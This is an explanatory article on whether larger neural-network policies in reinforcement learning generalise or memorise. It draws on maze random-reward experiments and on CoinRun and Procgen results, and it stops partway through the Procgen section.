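# Whether larger neural-network policies generalise better or memorise more in reinforcement learning

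## What generalising and memorising mean for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent plays a game or steers a simulated robot many thousands of times, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. A neural network usually chooses the actions. The network can score well by learning a skill, such as jumping over obstacles wherever they appear, or by memorising details of the games it practised on, such as where the obstacles stand in one of them. Whether a larger network tends to learn the skill or memorise the details is an old question in machine learning. It is harder to answer in reinforcement learning because a larger network often learns more of both.

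### States, returns and policies

At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the positions of all the objects in a game. The agent receives an observation, often an image, which may show only part of that state. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as reaching the exit or dying. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps observations to an action or to probabilities over actions.

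The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

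Value-based methods train a network to predict Q, and the policy then picks the action with the highest prediction. Training moves each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted best prediction for the next state. The best-known value-based method is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. The expectation usually comes from a learned value function. In that case, the policy is called the actor and the value function the critic, and the two may share a network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy and makes several passes over each batch of experience.

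### Why a training score cannot reveal memorisation

Many environments consist of levels, each of which is one instance of the environment, such as a single maze or game map. A program usually generates each level from a random seed, a number that always produces the same level. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat the seed as a context that stays fixed through an episode and determines everything about the level except the available actions. An experimenter can therefore train the agent only on levels from, say, 500 seeds, then stop all learning and score the policy on levels from other seeds.

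For a long time, few experimenters tested policies in environments separate from those used for training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes it as customary to train and test in the same environments. This was risky on the field's standard benchmark, a collection of Atari 2600 games, because each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome.

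Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* what an agent could gain from memorising. They tested the Brute, which has no neural network. It stores a tree of the histories it has visited and follows the best path found so far, with occasional random actions. After 50 million frames of the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. The researchers then changed the game so that at every step, with probability 0.25, it repeated the previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell to 3,123. The Brute beat DQN in only two of the five games tried, but in those two a memorised sequence earned a higher training score than a policy that reacts to the screen.

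Making the controls unreliable exposes an agent that replays a fixed sequence of moves. It is less likely to expose a policy that recognises a maze and has memorised where its rewards are, because that policy can still reach them after a move goes wrong. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 mazes. They found that added randomness did not necessarily prevent or detect overfitting, which is when an agent does well in training but not in new situations. Agents reached optimal training scores with every size of training set, but their test scores varied widely, and those trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new ones.

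*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. One experiment deliberately imitated the earlier Atari custom by giving agents the levels in a fixed order and moving them on after each success. Most agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers replaced the fixed sequence with random levels, scores collapsed, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

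### Test score and generalisation gap

Separating the levels yields two measurements. The test score is the average return on levels never used in training. The generalisation gap is a difference:

generalisation gap = average return on training levels − average return on test levels

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) applies this formula to two finite samples of levels from one source. The measured gap is therefore an estimate, and a few unusually hard test levels can inflate it.

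A small gap between training and test scores does not by itself show that a policy generalises well. Kirk and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero. On some Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found a fairly small gap only because both scores were poor. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. They argue that the gap can still be useful because benchmark games seldom resemble the eventual use. Someone deploying an agent may prefer the algorithm whose score drops less, even if its test score is lower, because its training score better predicts how it will perform in use. This argument matters less when comparing network sizes on a single benchmark, where the test score already measures the performance of interest.

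The generalisation gap is only an indirect sign of memorisation, which means fitting facts that hold for particular training levels and are useless elsewhere. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defines memorisation as what networks do when trained on noise, where there is little else to learn. Training agents in mazes with random rewards applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. On ordinary levels, a network can memorise some layouts and also learn the skill.

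### Held-out levels and out-of-distribution tests

Held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels and differ only in their seeds. An out-of-distribution test uses levels or tasks that differ systematically from anything the training process could produce. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) makes nearly the same distinction between "within-task" and "out-of-task" generalisation.

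The second kind of test varies widely in recent work. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the physical parameters of simulated robots, and PPO's training score climbs while its score under the altered physics stays low. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts the agent much farther from its goal than it ever was in training. *Tape* (2026) uses cellular automata, rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule, and withholds entire rules until the test. PPO succeeded in 7.0% of episodes under familiar kinds of rule and 4.2% under withheld ones, a relative drop of two fifths from an already very low score.

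Most of the evidence on network size comes from held-out levels, including the results on Procgen and on CoinRun, the platform game from Cobbe et al. (2019). A high score on such levels shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of familiar parts, but it is weak evidence that the policy can handle new physics or longer journeys.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests models of different sizes on held-out tasks, using teams of agents trained on recorded data rather than live play. As the model grew from 116,000 to 13 million parameters, scores rose on both the training tasks and the held-out tasks. Adding more data from the same training tasks raised only the training score.

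### Width, depth and parameter count

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Width is the number of units in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is roughly the number of weights.

In a fully connected layer, every unit is connected to every input, so a layer with m inputs and n units has m × n weights. A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of H units and c outputs has H(d + c) weights. For 100-pixel images of the ten digits, that is 110H weights, so doubling the width of the hidden layer doubles the number of weights. A second hidden layer of the same width adds H² weights between the two hidden layers, and doubling the width quadruples that number.

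Agents that see images mostly use convolutional layers. Such a layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern learned in one corner is available in the others. Each filter produces one map of responses, called a channel, and the number of channels is the layer's width. A layer with s × s filters that turns a input channels into b output channels has s²ab weights. If every layer gets k times as many channels, the count becomes

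s² × (ka) × (kb) = k² × s²ab

With 3 × 3 filters, 16 input channels and 32 output channels, a layer has 4,608 weights. Doubling both channel counts gives 18,432, four times as many. The rule is approximate for a whole network, because the first layer's input stays at three colour channels, so that layer grows only by a factor of k. On Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the channels by 1, 2 and 4, which makes the largest network about 16 times the size of the smallest. A similar rule holds outside convolutional networks. The multi-agent models above grew mainly through a twelvefold increase in width, from 64 to 768, and their parameter count rose about 112-fold, not far from 12² = 144. Adding layers of the same width increases the parameter count only in proportion to the number of layers added.

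Very deep networks are hard to train. Residual networks make this easier by adding each block's input to its output, so each block only has to learn a correction to its input. The original DQN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. IMPALA, the larger architecture in the CoinRun experiments, is a residual network, and its biggest variant has five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels. Because this variant is both deeper and wider, comparing it with the smaller one cannot separate the effects of depth and width.

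Parameter count also differs from capacity, which is how large and irregular a set of levels a network can fit in practice. Arpit and colleagues distinguish between what a network could represent with some setting of its weights and what training actually reaches. The two can differ greatly in reinforcement learning. For example, the small DQN-style network almost completely failed to train on Procgen.

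### Two expectations about size

In the classical view, enlarging a network helps until it can represent the right answer. Beyond that point, the extra capacity fits chance features of the training data, and test performance should fall. Wilson (2025) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Experiments in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, had the opposite result. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits. Thirty-two units were enough to reach zero training error, yet test error kept falling as the networks grew wider, even on a version of the data with 5% of the labels randomly changed. They suggested that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that are simple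 in some sense, and that extra units make simpler solutions available. In some settings, test error rises before it falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already accommodates such results, because parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity. One bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

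R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the expected error of a solution h, R̂(h) is its error on n independent training examples, and Δ is the range of possible errors. P(h) is the weight given to h before any data is seen, and it can be higher for simple solutions. The bound does not depend on how many other solutions the network could express, so the bound on expected error can be low even for a huge network if training finds a solution that fits the data and has a short description. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly, and calls the reason an open question.

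The formula extends to policies if each training level counts as one example and low return counts as error, but the guarantee is weak. With δ = 0.05, a policy that can be described in 1,000 bits, which is very few for a neural network, has a penalty term of about 83% of the score range with 500 training levels and 19% with 10,000. Large policies may generalise well, but at common training-set sizes only experiments can show that they do.

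Those experiments are harder to interpret than the ones on digits. Every digit network above 32 units fitted its training data perfectly, so the differences in test error came from the kind of solution each network found. Small policies, however, often fall short of the best training score. An agent's behaviour also determines its training data, so a policy that survives longer practises on later parts of each level. A larger network may therefore get a better test score because it trained more successfully, even if it is no more biased towards simple solutions.

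### An invented example

Suppose four networks play a game with a maximum score of 10.

| Network | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Large | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Barely learns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large, memorising | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The large network has the best test score of the four, but the gap between its training and test scores is three times the small network's. A researcher could correctly report that it generalises better, based on the test score, or that it overfits more, based on the gap. The network that barely learns has a gap of zero but is useless because it scores poorly in both training and testing.

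The test score equals the training score minus the gap, so a change of network alters it by

change in test score = change in training score − change in gap

The large network scores 4 points higher than the small one in training, but its gap is 2 points wider, so it scores 2 points higher on new levels. A larger network does better on new levels whenever its gap grows by less than its training score. In the last row, the training score also rises by 4 points but the gap grows by 5, so the network scores 1 point lower than the small one on new levels. It has memorised more of the training levels and lost some of the skill that carries over to new ones.

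A single network can begin to generalise and then memorise as training continues. In the 2018 experiments by Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, a simulated arm had to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes. With only one training seed, the policy first found a simple behaviour that worked slightly better on the test seeds. As training continued, it fitted the one starting arrangement it was trained on, and the test score dropped.

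The large network, with scores of 9 and 6, may still have memorised as much as the network with 9 and 3, or more. It may have stored details of its training levels while also learning a skill that doesn't depend on them. Detecting those stored details requires examining the network's internals, for instance by estimating the mutual information between its internal activity and the identity of the level, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other.

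## Memorising mazes with random rewards

The main evidence that capacity lets an agent memorise its training levels comes from the 2018 maze study by Zhang and colleagues, who adapted a test from image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but it classified 86% of the test images correctly. Training accuracy alone therefore could not show whether the network had learned anything that applied to new photographs.

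Agents would not necessarily behave the same way. Networks in reinforcement learning were usually smaller than image classifiers, and an agent passes through many different states in every level. Such a network might not have been able to memorise them all.

### The mazes and the agents

The mazes are grids seen from above. The simplest kind, Basic, is an open room of 9 × 9 squares. Blocks has 13 × 13 squares and eight obstacles, and Tunnel has internal walls that form corridors. Every maze contains five objects. Two are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and the fifth is a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode. An agent loses 1 point if it fails to reach the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1.

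The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, with separate channels for the walls, each object and the agent. Its actions are to move in one of four directions or stay put. Zhang and colleagues trained it with A3C, an actor-critic method in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. Four copies trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, while a fifth played only test levels and did not update the network.

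Training sometimes fails because of an unlucky starting point, so the researchers ran 20 agents for each setting. For each run, they randomly chose an architecture from a fixed pool, a learning rate, and the strength of a bonus for varied actions. The scores below are averages over the three agents with the best training scores. This selection suits a test of what networks can memorise, but the averages give little information about a typical run.

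### Flipping the rewards

In the random-reward test, each object's reward in the training levels flips sign independently with probability p. The level's seed determines the flips, so an object that takes away a point in one maze does so every time the agent returns to that maze. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and discarded any assignment in which every object had a negative reward. The test levels kept the ordinary rewards.

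At p = 0, the agent can learn one rule about which objects to collect that holds in every maze. At p = 0.2, the rule holds for four objects in five, and the agent has to memorise the exceptions to earn the maximum reward. At p = 0.5, each reward's sign is random, so the agent cannot predict an object's value from its type. It can score well only by recognising the maze from its layout and remembering which objects there give positive rewards. High training scores at p = 0.5 must therefore come from memorisation, and the memorised rewards do not help on the test levels.

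### Scores for three kinds of network

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary convolutional networks for most experiments. On the Basic mazes, they also tried fully connected networks and a larger set of convolutional networks called Big-ConvNets.

| Training levels | Score | Fully connected | ConvNet | Big-ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training, p = 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | Training, p = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
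| 1,000 | Training, p = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | Training, p = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | Test, p = 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | Test, p = 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | Test, p = 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | Test, p = 0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

All three kinds of network memorised 1,000 random mazes almost perfectly. They fell clearly short only at 10,000, where the Big-ConvNets scored 1.6 and the ordinary ConvNets 1.2. On regular mazes, every kind of network reached the full score of 2.1 in training, whatever the number of levels, so their test scores differ because some generalise better than others.

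The extra capacity did little harm on new mazes. Across four training-set sizes and four values of p (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5), the Big-ConvNets had a lower test score than the ordinary ConvNets in only two of the 16 combinations. Both combinations had just 10 training levels, and agents with either network were failing there anyway. The score fell from −0.1 to −0.3 on regular mazes and from −0.6 to −0.9 at p = 0.5. The improvement from 1.2 to 1.4 with 100 regular levels is weak evidence that larger networks generalise better, since it compares two averages of three selected agents. The results are stronger evidence that a network can gain capacity to memorise noise without generalising worse.

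In the mazes with p = 0.2 and 10,000 levels, the Big-ConvNets raised the training score from 1.6 to 1.8 and the test score from 1.5 to 1.7. They apparently fitted more of the exceptions and also followed the general rule better. Arpit and colleagues had found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. When they replaced some training images with noise, the best score on new digits required a larger network than it did with clean data. They suggested that a larger network can fit the noise without interfering with learning the real digits. However, they found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

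### How large the networks were

The ordinary ConvNets had two to five convolutional layers with 11 or 64 channels. The Big-ConvNets had two to seven layers and up to 512 channels. The fully connected networks had two or three hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units. If the input has seven channels (one for walls, five for objects and one for the agent), the largest ordinary ConvNet has about 88,000 weights before its output layer and the largest Big-ConvNet has about 7.6 million. The fully connected networks range from about 0.36 million to 2.7 million.

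The comparison of sizes is imperfect because depth and width grow together. The two smallest designs in the Big-ConvNet pool are also in the ordinary pool, so a few of the best "big" agents could in principle have been small ones.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much these agents memorised. The fully connected networks had at least four times as many weights as the largest ordinary ConvNet, yet they scored only 0.1 higher on 10,000 random mazes. A shortage of weights does not easily explain why their score stopped at 1.3. Storing five coin tosses for each of the 10,000 mazes takes about 50,000 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random sequences and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 bits per parameter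 in much smaller models. Even at the lower rate, the smallest fully connected network could store about 280,000 bits.

Those rates come from other architectures and from supervised training, so the calculation is rough. It still suggests that training was part of the difficulty. An agent has to walk to each object to find out what it is worth, and work out which of many earlier moves led to the reward. The Big-ConvNets may have memorised more partly because they were easier to train.

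### The explanation from inductive bias

Zhang and colleagues explain the test scores by inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In a regular maze, an object has the same value wherever it lies. A convolutional network can learn that value once because it reuses its filters across the maze, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each position and must learn the value square by square. With random flips, an object's value depends on the whole layout, so convolution loses this advantage.

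Results from the Big-ConvNets suggest that having less capacity to memorise was not the only reason the ordinary ConvNets generalised better than the fully connected networks. The Big-ConvNets memorised more random mazes than the fully connected networks (1.6 against 1.3 with 10,000 levels) and still did better on new regular mazes (1.4 against 0.9 with 100 levels). However, the ConvNets' advantage depended on regular rewards. At p = 0.4 with 10,000 levels, the fully connected networks had the best test score, 0.8 against 0.5 for the ordinary ConvNets and 0.6 for the Big-ConvNets.

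Shared filters explain why convolutional networks beat fully connected ones, but not why enlarging a convolutional network did no harm, since both sizes share filters in the same way. The usual explanation is implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that this explanation has a gap. Classical theory guarantees a small difference between training and test error when the whole class of solutions a method can reach is simple, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary data. Networks can be trained to fit random labels, so the class is not simple, even when it includes only solutions that training can reach. Newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the one solution that training finds, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that robustly links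 any such notion of simplicity to good generalisation.

The bound that Wilson uses applies to individual solutions, but someone must decide which solutions count as simple before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a different encoding can turn a short description into a long one. The maze explanation is stronger where it relies on a specific match between filters that work the same everywhere and rewards that are the same everywhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defining such a match in general remains an open problem.

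### Why random starts and sticky actions missed the overfitting

Experimenters who had no separate test levels often added randomness to the game instead. Zhang and colleagues tried two common methods. With random starts, the agent begins each episode at a random square of the same maze. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, as in Machado and colleagues' Atari experiments.

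Neither method prevented overfitting when the researchers used it in training. Test scores rose a little, but on Basic mazes the agents still fitted random rewards almost optimally when the training set was small. Combining the two methods made large sets of random Blocks mazes harder to memorise but made no significant difference to training scores on Tunnel mazes.

The researchers then trained agents without added randomness and introduced it only when testing them on their training levels. On Basic mazes, agents that did badly on new levels still scored high on their training levels under both kinds of randomness.

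Episodes from one agent, trained on only 10 Tunnel mazes, suggest why. When a sticky action pushed it one square off course in a maze it had trained on, it walked back and collected everything of value. Its choices were slightly random during training, so it had probably already visited the squares near its usual route. Zhang and colleagues describe what it learned as a "soft" lookup table, one that tolerates small deviations. When they started the same agent in a distant part of the same maze, it stayed stuck in a corner for all 200 steps.

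Random starting points revealed that agent's memorisation, but not that of another agent, which had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. From a new starting point, this second agent went straight to the two objects that happened to give rewards in that maze. It had learned the general skill of navigation and had also memorised the objects' values. The researchers hand-picked these episodes as illustrations, but the average scores fit the same explanation.

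Making the actions stickier did not prevent memorisation. Even with a 99% chance of repetition, the agent trained on 10 mazes could collect everything of value in a familiar one, because the game repeated the action the agent had chosen one step earlier, which was usually still a sensible move. In another version, the game repeated the last action it had carried out. At 99%, this version kept executing the initial "stay", so every agent failed, including those that generalised well.

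Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to random starts for Atari, partly because a game that is random only at the start is predictable afterwards, so a method that replays stored moves can still do well. In the mazes, random starts caused more disturbance than sticky actions and were the better check. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate test levels even when the environment is already random.

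### Random rewards in control tasks and on digits

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* has a similar test for tasks without distinct objects. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau divided the range of one measurement, such as the angle of a pole, into three equal bins. With some probability, they multiplied the reward in a bin by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for each training seed. They trained on the altered rewards and evaluated on the original ones.

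The experiments used Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Thrower, in which a simulated arm throws a ball at a target. With one training seed, the networks learned the random rewards in both tasks. With 100 seeds, the random rewards had little effect, and the networks learned the original task. On Cartpole, performance collapsed only when every bin had a random multiplier. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau concluded that the network lacked the capacity to memorise so many random rewards.

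A lack of storage capacity is unlikely to explain the Cartpole result. The network had more than 260,000 weights and only 300 multipliers to memorise, one for each of the three bins in 100 seeds. It also received only the position and speed of the cart and the pole. Two seeds can produce nearly the same readings with different rewards, and the network can't identify the seed from those readings. In a maze, the network receives the layout at every step. This problem applies less to Thrower because its target is in a different place for each seed.

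Another weakness of Cartpole as a test of memorisation is that a good score on the original task does not show that the network ignored the noise. The original task gives 1 point for every step the pole stays up. An agent that finds any positive reward, even a random one, gains by keeping the pole up longer, so it also does well on the original task.

The digit experiment gives clearer evidence about size. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden image of a handwritten digit, uncovers a small window with each move, and earns a point when it names the digit correctly. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau replaced growing shares of the labels with random ones. The agent could still memorise all 10,000 training images, but only after the researchers increased the network's capacity by building it around ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. The paper gives no scores for smaller networks on the same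 images, so the experiment does not show how memorisation grows with size.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) measured that growth by training convolutional networks of eight widths on subsets of CIFAR-10. With random labels, the width needed to fit the training set grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. Sixteen times as many images would then require about three times the width, or nine times the weights. Networks with a broad range of widths could fit the true labels.

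### What a network can memorise and what it does memorise

At p = 0.5, the training score measures how much a network and its training method can memorise when rewards follow no general rule. In regular mazes, rewards do follow a general rule, and a network that could memorise every level may learn that rule instead.

Networks behave differently on noise and on regular data. Arpit and colleagues found that image classifiers learn simple patterns first and fit the irregular examples later. Attri and Guth compared 20 networks that started from different random weights. The networks largely agreed about new images when they had learned the true labels, but when they had memorised the same random labels, they agreed on the training images and gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones.

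Song and Ye directly studied whether small networks, similar in design to language models, learn a rule or memorise examples. Each network trained on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number and was tested on the rest. Some networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the training problems, yet learned to solve the unseen ones without any delay. This happened at sizes where learning the rule took less time than memorising an equal amount of random data.

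Larger networks memorised faster. The time to memorise followed the fitted formula

T ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

where T is the number of passes through the data and f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Doubling the number of parameters so that f falls from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the time from about 1,030 passes to about 110. The time to learn the rule fell less steeply, so sufficiently large networks fitted the training problems first and solved new ones only later, a delay known as grokking. With larger primes, which also meant more training data, no network size produced that delay consistently.

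Models sometimes use spare capacity to memorise, though. Morris and colleagues trained language models on ordinary text and measured how much information they stored about particular training passages, separately from what they learned about text in general. Larger models stored more about particular passages, and every model stored less about each passage as the training set grew. In reinforcement learning, the effect of size also varies with the test. In a later experiment with irrelevant details in the observations, a larger network memorised less, and on Procgen larger networks score higher on new levels.

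After training on 10,000 regular mazes, convolutional networks of both sizes scored 2.1 on training mazes and new mazes alike. Either network could also have memorised details of thousands of the training mazes.

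## Larger networks on unseen levels of CoinRun and Procgen

In the maze experiments, convolutional networks of both sizes scored close to the maximum on new mazes once they had 1,000 training levels, so the larger ones had little room to do better. The best-known evidence that larger networks generalise better comes from two later OpenAI studies, which used games that are harder to learn from the screen. In both, the larger networks scored higher on unseen levels. However, some of the networks differed in design as well as size, and part of the improvement came from the larger networks learning more in the same number of training steps.

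### Two networks on CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The episode ends if the character hits an obstacle or an enemy, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward, so a score out of 100 is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches it. The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image centred on the character, with two small squares in the corner that show its speed.

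Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on eight sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They estimated that an episode lasts about 100 steps and that the agent with the unlimited supply saw roughly 2 million levels once each. An agent with 100 levels therefore replayed each one about 20,000 times or more, and an agent with 16,000 levels more than 100 times. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and scored each final agent over 10,000 episodes.

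The study compared Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN. Nature-CNN is the original DQN network and has three convolutional layers. IMPALA-CNN, the smaller of the study's two residual networks, has 15 convolutional layers in three blocks.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN training | Nature-CNN test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN training | IMPALA-CNN test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
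| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN tied on new levels when trained on 100 levels, although Cobbe and colleagues describe IMPALA-CNN as better with every training set. At that size, both networks solved almost every training level and failed on a third of the new ones. From 500 training levels upwards, IMPALA-CNN was clearly ahead. It scored 84.8 on new levels after training on 1,000, while Nature-CNN needed 8,000 to reach 84.0.

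With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN scored 9.7 points higher than Nature-CNN on new levels, mainly because it transferred more of what it had learned. Its training score was only 1.3 points higher, but the gap between its training and test scores was 8.4 points smaller. With 16,000 levels, its lead was similar, at 10.2 points, but came mainly from learning the training levels better. Its higher training score accounted for 8.8 of those points and its smaller gap for only 1.4. Nature-CNN, trained on the same number of levels, failed in about one in nine episodes on its training levels.

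Faster learning probably does not explain the whole difference. With unlimited levels, where memorising does not help because levels do not repeat, IMPALA-CNN led by about 8 points after the same number of steps, compared with 17.5 points with 4,000 levels.

### Size and design in the CoinRun networks

Cobbe and colleagues then tried several larger networks. IMPALA-Large, a deeper and wider variant of IMPALA-CNN, outperformed it both when trained on 500 levels and when trained on an unlimited supply of levels, with three runs in each setting. Networks larger than IMPALA-Large brought diminishing returns and could take much longer to train, but the paper gives no scores for them.

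The networks' parameter counts are surprisingly close, although this ranking looks like a ranking by size. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives them as about 600,000 for Nature-CNN, 622,000 for IMPALA-CNN and 823,000 for IMPALA-Large. Counting the weights layer by layer from the standard designs gives the same totals and shows how many weights each layer has.

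| Network | Convolutional layers | Convolutional weights | Fully connected weights | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 3 | 76,000 | 524,000 | 600,000 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 15 | 97,000 | 524,000 | 622,000 |
| IMPALA-Large | 25 | 757,000 | 66,000 | 823,000 |

Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN differ by less than 4% in total parameter count, so the large differences between their test scores must come mainly from their design. IMPALA-CNN has five times as many convolutional layers, and its residual connections make those layers easier to train.

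IMPALA-Large has only a third more parameters than IMPALA-CNN, but almost eight times as many convolutional weights. Each block halves the height and width of its input, so IMPALA-CNN's three blocks shrink a 64 × 64 pixel image to an 8 × 8 grid, and IMPALA-Large's five shrink it to 2 × 2. IMPALA-Large therefore has a smaller fully connected layer, with far fewer inputs. IMPALA-Large's higher scores could come from the extra channels, the extra layers or the smaller final grid.

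Much larger networks did not necessarily do better. Song and colleagues trained a range of image classifiers on 100 CoinRun levels. Most reached the maximum training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 for AlexNet, an early design, to 6.5 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5. IMPALA-Large also scored 5.5, with the help of batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer during training. The scores are rounded to the nearest half point, which could hide small effects of depth.

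Regularisation also helped on CoinRun. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues reduced IMPALA-CNN's generalisation gap by penalising large weights and, to a lesser extent, by switching off random units during training. Covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles also raised the test score. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, although added randomness had barely helped the agents in the mazes.

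Enlarging a network and regularising it both improve the test score. These effects are compatible if, as Wilson argues for supervised learning, generalisation depends on which solution training finds and not on how many solutions the network could represent. A larger network can make a good solution easier to reach, and a penalty on large weights can steer training away from solutions that fit only the training levels.

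### Wider networks on Procgen

The Procgen study gives cleaner evidence about size, because three of its four networks differ only in width. Cobbe and colleagues made these three by multiplying the number of channels in each layer of IMPALA-CNN by k = 1, 2 or 4, and used Nature-CNN as the fourth. They trained each network on 500 levels of each of the 16 games for 200 million steps, with three random seeds, and tested it on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

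As they widened the network, the researchers changed only one training setting, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. For a network with k times as many channels, they divided the rate by √k, so it fell from 0.0005 for the narrowest IMPALA network to 0.00025 for the widest. Under their initialization method, a layer with k times as many channels starts with weights about √k times smaller, so an unchanged learning rate would have made each update alter the wider network proportionally more.

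Scores in the 16 games have different ranges, so Cobbe and colleagues put them on a common scale before averaging:

normalised score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average return. R_min is the return of an agent that trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is the highest score possible in practice, or an estimate of it. At the hard setting of Miner, a digging game, R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 20, so a return of 10 gives a normalised score of 0.46.

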